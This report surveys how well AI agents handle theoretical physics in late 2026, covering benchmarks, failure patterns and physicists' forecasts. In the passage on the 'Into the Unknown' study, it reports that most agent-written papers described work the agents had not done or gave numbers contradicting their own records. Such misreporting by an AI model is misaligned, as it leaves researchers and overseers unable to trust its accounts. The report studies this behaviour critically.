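| Optical response of a material | 0 of 3 | Derivation did not start from the required operator |
| Hartree-Fock calculation for electrons in graphene | 0 of 3 | Screening left out, among other physics mistakes |

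Astra could do the mathematics in the first four tasks, and most of the failures were in the surrounding argument. Someone who only wanted the numbers might have been satisfied with many of those runs.

In the graphene task, Astra had to decide what to include in the calculation, whereas in the Hartree-Fock test of 2024, physicists wrote out every step for GPT-4. Astra used the full strength of the external electric potential that held the electrons in place. It should have accounted for screening, in which other electrons move in response to the potential and weaken it. The instructions for a set problem would normally have mentioned this. The reviewers noted that an inexperienced human might also have left it out.

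### PRL-Bench and unsolved problems

PRL-Bench, from April 2026, is somewhere between a set problem and a research project. Its 100 tasks come from papers published in *Physical Review Letters* from August 2025 onward, in astrophysics, condensed matter, high-energy physics, quantum information and statistical physics. Each task has several parts, with points for final answers and sometimes for recognising a physical principle. A grading model compares the answers with the key and converts the points to a score out of 100. The best model tested scored below 50.

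One sample task is about a lattice gauge theory, which describes a force field on a grid. The solver has to find how the lowest energy of a 5 × 5 grid responds to a change in the coupling, then follow a disturbance through a 6 × 6 grid over time. The calculation is demanding, but the task specifies the type of approximation, the grid size and the time step, which is much more help than an agent gets in the strontium task.

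The main failures included conceptual errors and wrong formulas. Models also lost track of long derivations and left solutions incomplete. The team behind the benchmark thinks the main cause was poor planning over long tasks. It later reported, in *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agent for Frontier Physics Research*, that its own agent system, PhysMaster, substantially reduces these problems by trying several approaches and consulting trusted sources.

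The PRL-Bench score is now weak evidence about the best agents, because it predates GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 and the models could not search the literature. The marking may also have some faults. The last part of the sample task is worth five points in the question but eight in the answer key.

A harder test uses projects that nobody has finished. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed a total of 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and listed the conditions a good study would have to meet. The fields included quantum computing and plasma physics, and all the work could be done in code. Nine agents each wrote one paper per study, with no time limit, and none of the 135 papers met every condition.

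Honesty was a bigger problem here than in Astra's runs on *FrontierPhysics*. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents never passed. Astra was also the judge, which may have helped it.

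The complete lack of successes is harder to interpret because some of the scientists wanted a method that beats an existing one, and nobody knows whether such a method exists. A good physicist might also fail to find one. The integrity failures are more informative because an agent can always report honestly that an idea did not work.

### Why near-perfect scores are compatible with these results

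Astra solved almost all of the TheoPhysEval problems, but a definite calculation comes late in a research project. Chandra and colleagues, who set the problems, point out that a physicist first needs a theory, then a good question about it, and then a way to turn the question into a calculation.

Sous gives an example from the study of phase transitions. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher could not solve the problem in three dimensions, so they solved it in 4 − ε dimensions, where ε is small, and then set ε to 1. For the simplest magnets, the exponent that describes how correlations spread near the transition comes out as

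ν ≈ 1/2 + ε/12

With ε = 1 this gives 0.58, reasonably close to the accurate value of 0.63. Deriving the 1/12 is now a textbook exercise and should be easy for the models of late 2026. But a model asked for the first-order term in ε doesn't have to think of expanding in ε, which was Wilson and Fisher's idea.

The pattern of failures also suggests that agents are missing particular decisions and not just making random slips. If Astra had an independent 23.2 percent chance of passing each run at its highest setting, it would pass about one of the 56 tasks in all three runs and about 31 at least once. It passed 9 in all three and only 17 at least once. Opus 5.5 passed 8 in all three and 25 at least once, where chance would give about 1 and 35. Faulty tasks could produce some of this pattern, since no agent can pass them. But the reviewers often found the same omission in all three runs, as with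 the missing screening, so trying again is unlikely to help much.

Physicists also change their plans during a project. If a problem proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues have found current agents poor at this, though they stress that this is only their experience and they cannot quantify it. Sous describes agents that drift, make inconsistent choices and forget earlier work over a week-long project. A set calculation rarely exposes these weaknesses, because it gives the agent a fixed target and usually takes hours at most.

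## What do physicists who use the models conclude?

As of late 2026, most physicists who use the models agree that the best models can do nearly any calculation that someone has properly defined. They disagree about how soon models will choose good calculations for themselves, and about how much that would matter. A few of their opinions are based on measurements, but most come from personal use. Several of the physicists work for AI companies, advise them or get free access to their models.

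### A list of weaknesses from 2025

Lu and colleagues, including the quantum theorist Ignacio Cirac and the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, posted a position paper in 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They argued that models lacked physical judgement and reliable reasoning, and that better prompts could not fix this. They said that to be useful in real research, models would need special training in physics and tools that check their work against physical principles.

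Later evidence counts against that last claim. TheoPhysEval tested ordinary commercial agents, and GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. However, AI companies may have done some of the special training themselves. 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Kagan-Kans's interviews with physicists, mentions students who earn $80 to $100 an hour writing training problems for data companies.

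The recent strong-force calculations with Claude suggest that the paper's criticism about frequent mistakes in algebra and calculus is also out of date for the best models. The same is true of its criticism that models go wrong when a familiar problem is changed slightly. Many of the TheoPhysEval problems are altered versions of published ones, though some of the weaker agents copied formulas for the wrong number of dimensions.

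The points about judgement have held up better. In one of the paper's examples, a physicist wants to describe a set of spins that interacts with its surroundings, which are also spins. Unless the prompt forbids it, a language model may put both sets on the same lattice sites, which makes no physical sense. Astra made a similar mistake in the graphene task when it left out screening. Agents also still tend to guess when instructions are incomplete, instead of asking.

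Lu and colleagues also thought that models lacked taste, by which they meant a preference for simple and revealing solutions. Take a particle in a potential that is the same on the left and the right, so that V(x) = V(−x). Its average position in a state of definite energy is

⟨x⟩ = ∫ x |ψ(x)|² dx

The probability |ψ|² is the same at x and −x, so the two sides cancel and the average is zero. A physicist sees this without knowing ψ, while a model might look up ψ and work through the integral. Models have since been better at finding simple arguments like this than the paper suggests. For example, Claude's proof about jammed spheres was simpler than anything Parisi and Zamponi had tried.

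### Schwartz's scale of graduate years

Schwartz, who supervised Claude's C-parameter calculation, compares models with PhD students. In his department, first-year theory students mostly take courses. Second-year students get a well-defined project with an established method, and older students choose their own direction and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong. Schwartz thinks models reached the first-year level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any Harvard course, and the second-year level by December 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. He expected them to reach PhD or postdoc level around March 2027 "by blunt extrapolation".

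If models advance by one year of graduate study every four months, the 15 months from December 2025 to March 2027 would add nearly four years, bringing them to about the end of a PhD. But this extrapolates from only two points, and the second is based mainly on one project in which Schwartz had to check every step. After their tests with Maple, Hell and Thiele rated the newer Claude Opus 4.6 as only a first-year student. Neither they nor Schwartz based their ratings on giving real students the same work.

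Models also acquire skills in a different order from students, which the scale doesn't account for. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, calculated the nine-loop amplitude but failed most of its projects in *FrontierPhysics*.

Schwartz has since made a bolder prediction. According to *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026), he told an American Physical Society meeting in March 2026 that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He measured a model's intelligence by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which he said grows about tenfold a year. But the number of parameters measures a model's size, so counting them adds little to his scale.

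Schwartz (2026) explains in *Claude-shaped science* that he later stopped fighting Claude and let it look for problems that suited it. This led him to build the BootLoops toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for such calculations in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. The connections it found were often correct but scientifically unremarkable, until Schwartz brought in experts who knew which questions mattered in those fields. This is one physicist's account, published on Anthropic's website, but it does report weaknesses in Claude's judgement. *BootLoops* states that the toolkit is for models working under human supervision, and contrasts it with systems that aim at autonomous science.

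### Raju's ceiling and Kahya's thesis

Raju, who started TheoPhysEval, told Kagan-Kans that models had roughly reached "the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". He does not plan a second version of the test. Physicists can give models unsolved problems instead, but he doesn't consider that an evaluation because there are no known answers.

Only the score of 49 out of 50, on problems that take an expert about a day, was measured. The ceiling is an inference, because TheoPhysEval contains none of the set calculations that take people months. Chandra and colleagues write in one place that some models may have surpassed the best researchers at concrete calculations, but in another that the models match them. No human took the test. The nearest thing to a human score is that the contributors' own first answers were apparently wrong for four or five problems.

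Raju was on sabbatical at Google DeepMind when the project began, according to a late 2026 New York Times report, which the Russian site ИноСМИ translated as *ИИ перевернул математику. На очереди физика?* His co-organiser, Praneeth Netrapalli, works at DeepMind. The connection doesn't seem to have helped Google, whose model finished 15 problems behind OpenAI's.

Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty answers in TheoPhysEval, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day. He told Kagan-Kans that it produces comments on pretty much every one. Karch is well placed to judge comments on his own papers, but he did not say how many identified real errors, and automatic reviewers do raise false alarms, as Hugging Face's critic agent did. OpenAI also gives him an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free, which is a reason for some caution about his enthusiasm,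 although admitting errors in his own work does not help his reputation.

Juan Maldacena, one of the best-known living theorists, makes the more modest claim that, in his experience, more and more physicists find the models helpful with calculations that used to be too long. He uses OpenAI's models for some calculations and for searching the literature, and acknowledged them in two papers in 2026. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. These acknowledgements are good evidence that leading theorists find the models useful, but they don't show how often the models were wrong or how much work they saved.

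In October 2026, Emre Onur Kahya, a physicist at Istanbul Technical University, wrote on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the main part of his doctoral work in ten hours. The original calculation had taken him a year and 500 pages of work by hand.

If the account is accurate, Claude can complete an assigned calculation far longer than those in TheoPhysEval. But Claude may have seen the thesis, or papers based on it, during training, and Chandra and colleagues found signs that models have memorised much of the physics literature. Redoing a calculation is easier than doing it first, because the first person has to find out which methods fail. Kahya also had the right answer to compare with. Schwartz, who had no such answer, claimed only a tenfold speed-up for his own project and spent much of the two weeks looking for Claude's mistakes.

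The main preprint server received about 30 percent more papers in high-energy theory from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to 虎嗅网. The largest yearly rise in the previous two decades was 8 percent. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but scientifically sound. This is his impression rather than a measurement, and there are more papers than anyone can read.

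### Taste in problems

Chandra and colleagues, who reported the best score, are also among the more careful doubters. They say that agents asked to propose new problems concentrate on details a human would find uninteresting. This is an impression rather than a measurement, as is their remark that agents are poor at changing direction. They add that other researchers may have had different experiences and that they are not making a forecast.

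Sous gives an example of the judgement that physicists have in mind. In 1983 Robert Laughlin set out to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs in a thin layer of electrons in a strong magnetic field. In the best-known case, the electrons fill one third of the lowest-energy states. Calculating the behaviour of so many interacting electrons directly was hopeless, so Laughlin guessed the wavefunction:

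ψ = ∏ (zᵢ − zⱼ)³ × exp(−Σ|zₖ|²/4)

Here zₖ is the position of electron k as a complex number, in suitable units, and the product runs over all pairs. The power 3 is odd, so ψ changes sign when two electrons trade places, as it must. It also vanishes when two electrons meet, which keeps them apart and lowers their repulsion energy. With N electrons, each z appears in N − 1 factors, so its highest power is 3(N − 1). That corresponds to about 3N available states, so the N electrons fill about one third of them.

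A 2026 model should be able to do all of these checks easily. Laughlin's achievement was to see that a guess with these properties would capture the physics, so he didn't need to do the full calculation.

Schwartz also thinks that models mainly lack taste, but by taste he means a sense of which research directions will be productive. He calls the models "profoundly creative". Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who spoke after him at the March meeting in a personal capacity, disagreed. He said that language models give the consensus answer to hard questions, and that physicists are at their best when they depart from it.

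The disagreement is partly about facts, and the few relevant cases support Schwartz's view. Claude's approach to the jamming identity was new to two experts, and GPT-5 suggested the central idea of Hsu's paper. But critics of that paper think the idea tests the wrong thing. Their criticism fits Hsu's description of the models as a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague".

Whether training can give models the taste they lack depends on the kind of taste. Lu and colleagues suggest rewarding models when human experts prefer their solutions. That could work for elegance, and perhaps for learning what physicists find interesting. It would work less well for predicting which research directions will succeed, because the results may take years to arrive. Matt von Hippel, who set the nine-loop challenge, would add that physicists don't agree on which research is best. He argues in *The Timeline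 for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026) that "the best research is not obvious", and that fashions and funding differ between subfields.

### Forecasts

Von Hippel was replying to Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic. Kaplan had suggested that within about three years AI could write papers as good as those of the top theorists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that physicists he knows think AI in physics is 6 to 12 months behind AI in mathematics.

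| Who | When | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | March 2026 | Level of a finished PhD or a postdoc | March 2027 |
| Schwartz | October 2026 | Most creative steps, and whole papers without help | Summer 2027 |
| Kaplan | Early 2026 | Papers as good as those of the top theorists | About 2029 |
| Schwartz | March 2026 | Models surpass human intelligence | 2031 |
| Schwartz and Ginsberg | March 2026 | Models may learn to ask good questions | By 2036 |

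Schwartz's October forecast is much more aggressive than the one he shared with Ginsberg seven months earlier, even if asking good questions is only one of the creative steps. By then he was running about 20 sessions at once, each with 10 to 20 agents, and Anthropic had given him free extra computing. This gave him more experience than almost anyone, but also a closer tie to the company.

The best available check is *FrontierPhysics*, where the top pass rate in November 2026 was 27.4 percent and the leading models were improving quickly. If that pace continues, agents may well write sound papers by the summer of 2027. Even a perfect score would not confirm the whole forecast, because the contributors chose the research questions.

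Raju expects the arrangement in which AI calculates and people think to last at least a few months, and says he doesn't know what comes after. He has stopped taking new PhD students until he has a better idea of what they will face. Janna Levin, an astrophysicist at Barnard College, told The New York Times that she feels pressed to finish her current work before AI does, and she says little about it in case someone gives the idea to a model.

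Others in the same report are more optimistic. Jim Halverson of Northeastern University, who advises a start-up called Physical Superintelligence, hopes physicists will build "intellectual skyscrapers" with AI. Michael Brenner of Harvard, who leads research on AI for science at Google, says there has never been a better time to be a physicist.

### What would count as an answer

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told The New York Times that theories have to be tested against nature, because a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe our universe. Quantum gravity is hard to test. Observing its effects directly in a collider would take about 10¹⁵ times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. With the same magnets, the radius of the ring would have to grow in proportion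 to the energy, from about 4.3 kilometres to roughly 450 light-years.

Physicists may soon face this problem in practice. On November 25, 2026, Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a new proposal for quantum gravity, with several calculations and proofs he had worked out with Astra over some months. Experts can check the derivations, but no experiment can currently test the theory. Daniel Harlow of MIT points out that no machine-checked proof can show that a theory of quantum gravity is the right one. Schwartz thinks this obstacle is temporary.

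Karch dismisses proofs that don't change what physicists believe. He wrote that OpenAI's proof of the existence of Yang-Mills theory merely tidied up for people with fussy mathematical standards, and that no physicist cares. David Gross, who led the committee that checked the proof, spent weeks on it, so he apparently did care. Both can accept the proof as correct and still differ on whether it is an advance in physics.

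Kagan-Kans also asked several physicists whether they would accept the answer to quantum gravity if it meant the end of physics done by humans. Schwartz would accept it. Maldacena doesn't mind who creates the knowledge as long as people can still understand it. Harlow would turn it down, and said he probably wouldn't read the result but would find a bar and play the piano instead.
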